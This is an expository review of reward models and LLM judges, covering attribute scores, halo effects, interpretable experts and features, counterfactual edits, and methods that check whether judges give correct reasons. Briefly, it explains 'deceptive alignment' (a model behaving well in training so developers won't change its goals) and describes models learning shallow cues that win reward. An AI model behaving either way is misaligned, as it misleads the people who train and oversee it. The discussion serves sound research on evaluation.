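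The qualities also overlap inside ArmoRM. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared the directions that represent four qualities in the model's internal numbers. The similarities ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, so the two most similar qualities, though supposedly separate, are almost the same measurement.

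Another possible cause of overlap is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every score. Someone who likes an essay's argument may also give it higher marks for grammar. A plain correlation can't distinguish this from real overlap, because good writers may be good at both. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore looked for correlation that remained after accounting for each essay's quality. Twelve language models graded 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. When a model gave all five scores in one answer, the scores showed a halo effect, and asking for each score separately halved it.

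It isn't clear that models show a stronger halo effect than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models' halo effect was at least as strong as that of trained human graders, but a stricter check on the same essay tasks found no credible evidence that it was stronger. The study is a preprint, and its figures for student essays may not apply to chatbot responses. Still, *HelpSteer* labellers rated all five attributes of a response together, so their general impression of it could influence each rating. ArmoRM might add to the problem because it computes all 19 scores from an internal representation that was first trained to predict overall preference.

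Splitting up a judgement can also make human ratings more consistent. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. Three people ranked the first group directly. For the second, they scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. They agreed more often on the individual qualities than on the first group's overall rankings, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall preference. The HelpSteer2 figures show the opposite pattern, with more agreement on helpfulness than on coherence, complexity or verbosity. The tasks and measures differ, and whether people find a single quality easier to judge probably depends on which quality it is.

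### Scores learned from another model

When a model supplied the training ratings, an attribute score predicts how that model would rate a response. ArmoRM's "truthfulness" score, for instance, estimates the truthfulness rating GPT-4 would have given. The HelpSteer researchers found GPT-4's ratings difficult to trust, particularly where nobody had checked them against human ratings. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes research in which language models often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

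Model judges score some attributes less reliably than others. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three judge models and 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The models agreed well with people about whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested what to do. They agreed less with people about brevity, on which the models passed about 90% of the explanations. The people also disagreed with one another about brevity, so part of the problem is that "brief enough" has no agreed meaning.

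Raters can also differ in strictness. In Sunkavalli's study, models whose scores correlated about equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores, one learned from people and one from GPT-4. Its developers kept them separate because the raters had used different instructions, and converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. This conversion gives the ratings the same range but doesn't correct for some raters being stricter than others.

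High accuracy on labels from a model can be misleading too. Quan trained small expert models to judge single qualities of role-playing chatbots, such as empathy, using labels from Baidu's Ernie Bot. The experts matched these labels 80–86% of the time, while the combined model matched people's overall preferences only 68% of the time. But Quan kept only the pairs of responses on which Ernie Bot gave the same answer in either order, which removed many of the close cases. The result shows that the experts learned to imitate Ernie Bot's clearer judgements of qualities such as empathy, but not whether users would agree with those judgements.

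A direct test of an attribute score would compare it with new human ratings of the same attribute. HelpSteer2 could provide such a test, because it set aside 5% of its data, just over 1,000 responses, and used the prediction error on them to choose which version of the model to keep. But the main results reported for both HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM are on RewardBench, which checks whether the preferred response gets the higher total score. A model could pass this check even if its correctness and helpfulness scores both measured general quality, or if the two labels were swapped. Even in a direct test, a poor match on complexity would be hard to interpret, because the human labellers agreed only moderately with one another.

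### Experts without names

Some reward models divide the judgement into parts that nobody has named in advance. A mixture-of-experts reward model contains several small scoring networks, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. The experts and router learn from ordinary preference pairs, so they don't need attribute ratings, but someone then has to work out what each expert does. People often do this by collecting the prompts for which an expert gets its highest weights and describing what those prompts have in common.

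Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, argue that this reveals which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. An expert that mostly handles medical questions might favour caution, detail or a friendly tone, and the routing weights would look the same in each case. They propose measuring the expert's contribution to the choice between responses A and B:

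Δcₖ = πₖ(x) [rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)]

Here πₖ(x) is the weight of expert k for prompt x, and rₖ is its score for a response. The last two columns of the worked example use this calculation, which also applies to ArmoRM, whose weights depend only on the prompt. For example, if both responses score 4 for correctness, correctness contributes nothing to the verdict, even if its weight is 0.6.

The researchers describe an expert by taking the ten pairs of responses to which it contributes most, positively or negatively, and asking a language model what the pairs share. They tested this with 20 experts on preferences from Reddit. The expert and the whole model preferred the same response in 93.4% of the examples ranked highest by contribution, compared with 77.9% of those chosen by routing weight in the same model. Five human annotators also found the examples chosen by contribution more coherent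 and their descriptions better, although they looked at only five experts per method.

These descriptions are still rough. On new Reddit examples, an expert's contributions correlated at 0.42 with a language model's judgement of whether the expert's description applied. Removing an expert changed the verdict in only about 8% of the examples where its contribution was largest, because the other experts usually favoured the same response. The researchers caution that an expert may not correspond to any clean, meaningful quality. A tidy description could therefore lead an evaluator to see a separate reason where the model has only a tendency shared among several experts.

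### Attributes that a program can measure

Another approach starts with features that software can calculate. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four to a scalar reward model: the length of the response, a toxicity score, an indicator of whether it refuses the request, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The score becomes:

r(x, y) = wᵀh(x, y) + φᵀf(x, y) + ψᵀ(h(x, y) ⊙ f(x, y))

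In this formula, h is the language model's representation of the text and f is the list of four features. The first term scores the text, the second scores the features, and the third lets the effect of a feature depend on the text. The researchers tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people picked the better of two responses, judging some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They used ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each model separated chosen from rejected responses. All ten scored below 0.74 without the features, and the best reached 0.84 with them.

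Length is a direct measure that an evaluator can check by counting. The other features are less direct. Toxicity is an estimate, and a response can be very similar in meaning to a question without answering it. The weights in φ also don't show a feature's full effect. Length, for example, can also influence the score through the text and the third term. Oprea and Bâra found that single features had weak effects on their own and mattered mainly in combination, so displaying four separate feature weights would leave out much of what affected the score.

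## What can a human evaluator question or change?

An evaluator who doubts a verdict may want to know what the model detected in a response, whether it missed anything, and how giving some quality more weight would affect the verdict. Attribute scores and written justifications help answer different questions.

### A true answer to the wrong question

Suppose a user asks "At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest?" Response A is "At sea level, water boils at 100°C. It boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air." Response B is "About 70°C." Everything in A is true, but it doesn't give the boiling point at the top of Everest.

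A model that scores the five *HelpSteer* attributes might score A at 1 out of 4 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence. (All the model outputs in this example are invented.) *HelpSteer* counts missing facts against correctness, but the scores don't show where the fault is, so an evaluator who takes the 2 to mean that A contains an error will look for a false sentence and not find one.

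A justification could show that a response answers a different question from the one the user asked: "Both sentences are true, but the user asked about Everest and the first sentence gives the sea-level figure." The evaluator can check this in seconds, and nobody had to list that kind of fault beforehand.

Scores are more useful than justifications when there are 10,000 responses to check. ArmoRM scores truthfulness and helpfulness, so an evaluator could list every response with high truthfulness and low helpfulness, and would probably find many true answers to the wrong question. Justifications for the same responses might use "off-topic", "incomplete" or "a misreading" for the fault, and someone would have to work out which terms mean the same thing before counting them. Justifications can also vary between samples. A generative reward model's justification might mention the missing altitude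 in one run and describe A as accurate in the next.

An evaluator can also change the weights on attribute scores and immediately recalculate the verdict. A justification has no weights to change, though the evaluator can rewrite the prompt and run the model again. The new verdict may then differ for reasons unrelated to the rewording.

However, changing the weights can't account for a fault that the list of criteria leaves out. If a model scores only truthfulness, clarity and politeness, and gives A and B the same three scores, their totals will be equal under any weights, even if the evaluator can see that B is better.

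### Criteria that change during grading

A fixed list of criteria is a problem partly because evaluators often don't know all their criteria before they start, as Shankar and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People changed their criteria as they graded because the outputs raised questions they hadn't considered. The researchers call this criteria drift.

In the study, nine people who had built software on language models used a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that agree with those marks. Eight of the participants evaluated a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets.

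Five of the nine evaluators wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

Two participants using EvalGen meant different things by a simple rule against hashtags. The first didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while the second wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second participant's grades. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," and the first had worked out what the rule should mean only after grading several outputs.

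Evaluators may discover new criteria as they read responses, which is a reason not to fix the criteria in advance. ArmoRM's developers chose its 19 attributes before any evaluator had used it. An evaluator who notices at the fiftieth response that many answers miss the question can't add a score for this without collecting new ratings and training the model further. They may also need to go back over the first 49 responses.

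Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. But the evidence is thin, because participants had at most 40 minutes and most were grading a task that the researchers had chosen, so some of their uncertainty may have come from unfamiliarity.

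A revised criterion isn't necessarily better. The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A reward model should follow the change only in the first case, and the study can't show which case applies.

A separate test in the same paper suggests that human input on the criteria can still help. The researchers compared EvalGen, using criteria they picked themselves, with a fully automated system. On product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while the automated system caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical conversations, both systems caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

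### Criteria written for the task

One way to handle changing criteria is to give them to the model when it judges a response instead of building them in during training. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained to read a written principle along with the prompt and the responses, reason about them, and then score and rank the responses. For the Everest question, an evaluator could write "Rank an answer to a different question, however detailed, below any answer to the question asked" and run the model again without retraining it.

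The researchers wrote 200 principles, trained the model on 150 and tested it on the other 50 to see whether it could follow new ones. It ranked 81.9% of response pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the general language model it was built from and between 63.0% and 71.4% for three scalar reward models. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, scored 82.5%.

The test's correct rankings came from four language models, including GPT-4.1, wherever enough of them agreed. Two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. The test therefore shows mainly that the model applies a principle as other models would, within limits people find acceptable. The model's training data came from a similar process without the human check, so the model may also have learned the other models' misreadings of the principles.

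The wording of the principle also matters. On RM-Bench, principles with clear priorities and structured rules led to more accurate verdicts than looser ones. Evaluators whose criteria are still changing could find it hard to write them as structured rules. People checked the benchmark in this study, but no evaluators wrote their own principles and used the rankings to make decisions.

*RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, a test of 487 samples that people labelled for faults such as repetition, irrelevant information or a missed requirement of the prompt, as in the sea-level answer. The benchmark includes only labels on which all three annotators agreed. This removes errors, but it also removes cases where people read a criterion differently, as with the hashtags, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle such cases.

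*AdaPRA* (2026) describes a reward model for data science that can revise the rubric (a written list of criteria) it is given. The model judges an AI agent's long sequences of actions and the files they produce, and it may be impossible to write a complete rubric for these beforehand. But if the model revises the rubric, the evaluator has to check that the new version still describes what they want.

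### Scores that a person can correct

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the cost of the ratings behind attribute scores. Its model predicts scores for ten named concepts, such as correctness, safety and readability, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM does. The response affects the reward only through these ten scores, a design called a concept bottleneck. An evaluator who thinks a readability score is wrong could in principle correct it and recalculate the reward. The model also estimates how uncertain each score is, which could help an evaluator decide which ones to check.

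During training, the model requests only the labels it is likely to learn most from. Each label records which of two responses does better on one concept. The researchers estimate the value of a label by sampling several plausible versions of the model's prediction, p, and calculating:

expected information gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that response B is more readable and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version has an entropy of only 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. A label would show which version is closer to the truth. If both versions say 50%, the gain is 0. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.)

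The model's accuracy on the concepts improved faster with labels chosen this way than with random labels, and its accuracy on preferences was about the same. GPT-4o supplied all the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues calculated the preferences as a weighted sum of those labels, so the ten concepts were bound to account for the preferences. Real people may care about something that isn't among them. No human labellers or users took part. The method needs fewer labels to train a model on a list of attributes, but adding an eleventh concept would still require new labels and more training.

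### Features that a person can adjust

Another approach is to look for adjustable parts that the model has already learned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents SARM, a reward model that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is 0, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the originals. Ideally, each entry, or feature, responds to one recognisable theme.

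The researchers train the autoencoder on general web text and attach it to the middle of a language model. In the largest version of SARM, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The model then learns a weight for each feature from ordinary preference pairs, so nobody has to rate separate attributes. The reward is the weighted sum of the features' activations. To describe a feature, the researchers use GPT-4o to suggest what the passages that activate it have in common. For example, a feature for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight.

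Changing one weight affects only the responses in which that feature is active. The researchers tested this on the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, and barely changed for the other responses. This suggests that a person could change one preference without disturbing the rest, although the result covers only one feature.

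The feature labels are less reliable than the arithmetic that produces the score. GPT-4o linked one feature to ethical considerations, but that feature was active both on advice about protecting sensitive information and on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An evaluator who raised its weight to favour ethical answers might also favour polite endings. An evaluator who wanted to penalise answers to the wrong question would first have to find a suitable feature among tens of thousands, and there may not be one.

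SARM shows that adjustable features don't have to make a model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 66.5 for ArmoRM. But Zhang and colleagues selected and adjusted the safety feature themselves, and don't report testing whether evaluators could do the same.

### Changing the response instead of the model

An evaluator can also question a verdict by editing a response and scoring it again. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this systematically for 15 attributes, including correctness, relevance and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected response better. The reward model then compares the edited response with the other, unedited response. An edit that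 flips the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual.

Suppose a scalar model gives the sea-level answer, A, a score of 0.9 and "About 70°C", B, a score of 0.5. An evaluator could try three edits, shown here with invented scores:

| Attribute | Edit | New score | Does the preference flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Change A's figure from 100°C to 90°C | A: 0.8 | No |
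| Assertiveness | Change B to "It is definitely about 70°C." | B: 0.6 | No |
| Verbosity | Change B to "About 70°C, because the air pressure is much lower at that height." | B: 1.1 | Yes |

A justification for this verdict might have praised A's accuracy, but A still wins after one of its figures is changed to a false one, so accuracy didn't decide the verdict. An evaluator who has only the justification can check whether A is accurate, but must edit the response to test whether accuracy affected the verdict. Editing also works on scalar models, which give no reasons, and lets the evaluator test suspicions that no justification mentions.

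Jiang and colleagues give an example in which two reward models reach the same verdict on different grounds. Both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number to one that tried to identify its owner. For each model, the researchers examined the five edits that most lowered its score for the preferred response. All five reversed the first model's preference, including edits to the response's manners and assertiveness, but only the edits to informativeness and sensitivity, which concerns private information, reversed the second's. The researchers consider the second model's preference more trustworthy, but an evaluator who saw only the two verdicts could not have told the models apart.

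The method also revealed that some replies scored higher after GPT-4o made them less appropriate by adding "the hell" to questions such as "What do you mean?" The researchers then tested five reward models on 110 pairs, and the models preferred the rude version between 15% and 75% of the time.

But a flip can be hard to interpret. The longer version of B in the table also gives a reason, so length alone may not have caused the flip. The researchers' prompt adds to the problem by telling GPT-4o both to change the named attribute and to make the edited response better or worse overall than the other one. A flip may therefore reflect changes that have little to do with the attribute.

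Often, none of the edits flips the preference. The method found at least one flip for each of the two responses in 80% of comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness, 69% from one about harmlessness and 33% from HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer. Without a flip, the evaluator learns that the preference stayed the same under those edits, but not what it depends on. The experiments included no human users, so they don't show whether people would draw the right conclusions from the edits.

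The 15 attributes also form a fixed list, although users can replace it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a language model to generate its own explanations, such as that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that restate details from the user's question. Another model tests an explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls, even if the reward model still ranks the two responses in the same order. Explanations that pass become positive examples for further training by direct preference optimization, the method also used to train Con-J.

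After this training, 38–48% of the explainer's suggestions passed the test, depending on the models, compared with 19–23% of attributes from the fixed list and 35–38% of suggestions from GPT-4o. More than half of the trained explainer's suggestions were still wrong or at least unconfirmed, so an evaluator would need to run the test before acting on one.

Explanations that pass can help developers correct a reward model. He et al. took responses that people had rejected, added superficial features that the explainer had identified, and trained the reward model to keep scoring them below the preferred ones. One model's accuracy on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5 mini, rather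 than human readers to grade the quality of the explanations.

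## Does the model give the right reasons for its verdict?

An evaluator can test a single verdict by editing the response. To measure whether a model usually gives the right reasons, researchers need something to compare those reasons with, such as the reasons people gave when they judged the same responses.

### Counting the reasons a model finds

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called rationale consistency, the share of humans' reasons for a verdict that the model also gives.

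Their data come from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, in which expert annotators chose between two responses and explained their choices in writing. The researchers had GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 pairs into separate points, keeping specific faults in either response and dropping vague, repeated or contradictory comments. Each pair had three to seven points, with an average of 4.37.

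The model under test reads the prompt and both responses, lists a fixed number of reasons (five, for example) in order of importance, and gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores the matches from 0 to 1. A reason that calls a response illogical without locating the fault scores 0. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. Over N pairs, rationale consistency is:

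RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / Hₖ

Sₖ is the highest total match score possible for pair k, and Hₖ is the number of reasons the human experts gave. If the experts gave four reasons and the model fully matches one and half-matches another, it scores 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. The formula subtracts nothing for a false reason, but each one uses up one of the model's places.

In one case, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips" about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The experts preferred response B and gave four reasons. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B.

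| Experts' reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

Both models would get full marks for their verdicts, but for their reasons o3-mini scores 0 out of 4 and o3 scores 3 out of 4. o3-mini gave B credit for stating in its heading that the ads were under 100 characters, but didn't check their lengths. An evaluator who relied on this justification would choose the right response but wouldn't learn that A never names the product. They also wouldn't learn about the fault in B, which doesn't support the verdict but matters to anyone who wants to use the ad.

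### Similar verdicts, different reasons

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. Those with more accurate verdicts generally gave better reasons too, but even the best found only about 40% of the reasons humans gave. Models with similar accuracy could also differ greatly in the quality of their reasons. The verdicts of o3-mini were about as accurate as those of o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but gave much worse reasons.

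The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that has goals of its own and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change them. A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons without any such goals, for example if it has learned that the better response often has tidier formatting.

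The results don't seem to depend on which model does the matching. Replacing a Qwen model with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, gave nearly the same scores (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit). Models also ranked similarly on 207 pairs of creative texts that other annotators had judged, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But both matching models used the same human reasons, so they could agree even if those reasons were incomplete.

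### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Training on verdicts alone can make a model's reasons worse. Con-J's justifications became less consistent with its verdicts during training, and Wang and colleagues found a related decline in how many human reasons their model gave. To prevent this, they multiply two rewards:

R = R_reasons × R_verdict

R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. R_reasons depends on how many human reasons the model finds and how early it lists them:

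R_reasons = (1/H) Σₖ P(k) m(k)

Here H is the number of human reasons, m(k) is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the model's first k reasons that match. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the model lists five, of which the first and third match. The score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

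The verdict has to stay in the formula. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted them.

The table shows the share of human reasons that one model found before training and after each kind of training.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

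The combined reward led to a large improvement on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. In creative writing, it raised the score only 1.4 points above the untrained model's, so its main benefit there was avoiding the damage done by training on verdicts alone.

That damage is easy to see in the model's reasons. Before training, 17.8% of them praised one response without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts raised the share to 62.0%, while the combined reward reduced it to almost zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking evidence carefully takes effort and has little effect on the verdict reward, so the model switches to easier cues that work nearly as well.

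However, any reasons the model adds after its last match don't change its reward under this formula, and training doesn't limit how many reasons it can give. The model could therefore end its list with trivial or false criticisms, which a human evaluator would still have to read.

The combined reward also improved verdicts. When the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with each reward, the combined reward raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which contains hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by 3.1 and 9.1 points, respectively. The researchers also used the larger reward models to train a chatbot, which scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test with the combined reward and 62.0% with the verdict reward. Both versions learned from the same pairs, but only the combined version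 also had the experts' reasons, so these gains measure the benefit of that extra information.

### Did the model find the reason that mattered?

Rationale consistency counts every human reason equally, even though one may have been decisive. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) instead checks whether a model identified the decisive factors. In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list, while response B gives a clinical account of anxiety. The reward model correctly prefers A, but for its bullets rather than its empathy, which is the reason given in the reference judgement.

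Lai and colleagues call such cases spurious correctness and measure how common they are:

S-Corr = correct verdicts with reasons that fail the check / all correct verdicts

Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference judgements. For HelpSteer3, it combines the comments of up to three human annotators. The other two benchmarks contain only verdicts, so the researchers tell Gemini which response won and ask it to explain why. If there is no important difference, they tell it to justify the verdict by minor factors such as tone or formatting. In these explanations, as in Con-J's hinted judgements, a model argues for a verdict it was given, even if that verdict is wrong.

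Gemini 3 Pro also decides whether each model's reasons match the reference. Its decisions agreed well with those of people who checked 53 cases, with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness ranged from 5.6% to 59.0% of correct verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro, which had written the references and graded the results, had the lowest rate. The rate for GPT-5 in its thinking mode was 11.7%.

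For training, the reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the reasons pass, and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, replaces Gemini as the checker because Gemini would cost too much to run so often. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% |
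| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training on verdicts doesn't always make reasons worse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it slightly reduced spurious correctness (correct verdicts with faulty reasons), from 45.8% to 44.6%. R-Align reduced it to 34.6%.

Lai and colleagues give evidence that the reasons matter even if nobody reads them. Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same verdict accuracy on three benchmarks, but spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers used each to train a chatbot, the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse and the other improved. Across a handful of reward models, the resulting chatbots' performance had a correlation of 0.947 with the share of cases with both a correct verdict and sound reasons, compared with 0.366 for verdict accuracy alone. With so few models,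 several of them variants of one another, the exact figures could easily change.

### Learning from human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that many correct verdicts come with poor reasons because a model choosing between only two verdicts can often guess the right one. Maths problems have many possible answers, and the paper found that models rarely reached the correct one through invalid working. On HelpSteer3, by contrast, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

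The researchers wanted an automatic way to recognise a flawed critique, and compared several methods on 49 cases they had labelled by hand. When they asked GPT-5 mini whether a critique was sound, its answers matched their labels 49.0% of the time. When they had it extract the main points from the model's critique and a human one and compare them, the figure was 85.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73.5% and 91.8%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that language models judge a critique much more accurately when they compare it with a human's.

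Training therefore adds a bonus for agreeing with the human critique. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, plus a bonus λ if the critiques' main points agree closely enough. The measure of agreement is again F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's points that match a human point, and R is the share of the human points that the model also makes. The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5. Unlike rationale consistency, F1 falls if the model adds points that the human didn't make.

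Most preference datasets contain no human critiques to compare with the model's. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to conflicting reward signals. They therefore train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned. It learns from the cases with human critiques and supplies the bonus for the rest. The researchers keep updating MetaRM because the reward model's critiques change during training, and a fixed version became less accurate.

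With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without it. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, which leaves out one of the seven.) Its critiques also became more varied, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on one dataset, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on verdicts. They used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often.

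Another test suggests that the content of the critiques also improved, which varied wording alone doesn't show. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise answers using only the critiques. On a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the model trained on verdicts. As in the test of Con-J's justifications, though, the reader was another language model, not a person.

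### Turning critiques into a checklist

A single bonus doesn't tell the model which points it missed. *EnGRICH* keeps that information by turning human critiques into checklists. One model, the rubric generator, learns from 12,000 pairs with human critiques to list the points that a good critique of two responses should cover. A second model, the verifier, marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The score is:

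q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. If the checklist has four points, a critique that covers two and omits two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it misstates one of the other two instead of omitting it, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. A critique therefore scores higher for omitting a point on the list than for misstating it. A correct verdict earns 1 + λq, and a wrong one earns 0.

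The checklist also helps when every judgement the model samples for a pair is wrong. All the rewards are then 0, so the model has nothing to learn from. The researchers pick one of the failed judgements, give the model the checklist with the verifier's marks, and ask it to try again without telling it which response should win. If the new verdict is correct, the new judgement becomes a training example.

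Because the generator reads only the prompt and responses, it can also write checklists for pairs that have no human critiques. The researchers used 48,000 such pairs. After training, the reward model works without the generator or verifier.

They also retrained the same base models with earlier methods. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
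| Reward for the verdict | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency (Wang and colleagues) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, neither earlier method clearly beats training on verdicts, although both did in the papers that introduced them. Rationale consistency may show no clear advantage partly because it needs human reasons, so it used only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. The base models also differ, and the group that ran the comparison had designed one of the competing methods. The benefit of supervising reasons seems to depend heavily on how much data has critiques and how the training uses them.

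The critiques also improved. With the checklist score in the reward, 17.1% of the Gemma model's correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without it. GPT-5.5 assessed reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

### Checking reasons without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, question whether justifications should be compared with references at all, since a valid reason can differ from the reference and a reason that resembles it can rest on a false claim. Their method, DECERT, treats a justification as an argument for the verdict and gives it three scores.

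Soundness measures whether a justification's claims are true of the responses and whether its conclusions follow from those claims. To check this, DECERT splits the justification into claims and uses a model trained to detect whether one text supports another. It rates a conclusion only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on.

Coverage measures whether the justification addresses the important issues. A language model lists up to six of these issues after reading the prompt and responses, but not the justification. DECERT then matches them one to one with claims, giving less credit for unsupported claims.

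Decision support measures whether the established claims are enough to justify the verdict. DECERT gives each criterion a weight, and for general conversation these are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If every comparison is a win, a loss or a tie, the calculation amounts to:

B = weight of criteria shown to favour the chosen response − weight of criteria shown to favour the other − weight of criteria left open

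decision support = (1 + B) / 2

If the justification says the two responses tie on a criterion, that criterion adds nothing to B. A criterion the justification doesn't mention counts against the verdict, because the other response might be better on it.

For the question about the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, one response gave the sea-level figure and the other was "About 70°C." If a justification for the second response establishes only that it answers the question asked, B is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and decision support is 0.30. If the justification adds that the second response is more complete and that the two are equally correct, B is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 and decision support is 0.70. Most people would find the first justification sufficient, but DECERT scores it low because it doesn't rule out the other response winning on the remaining criteria. The method could therefore reward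 longer justifications than an evaluator needs.

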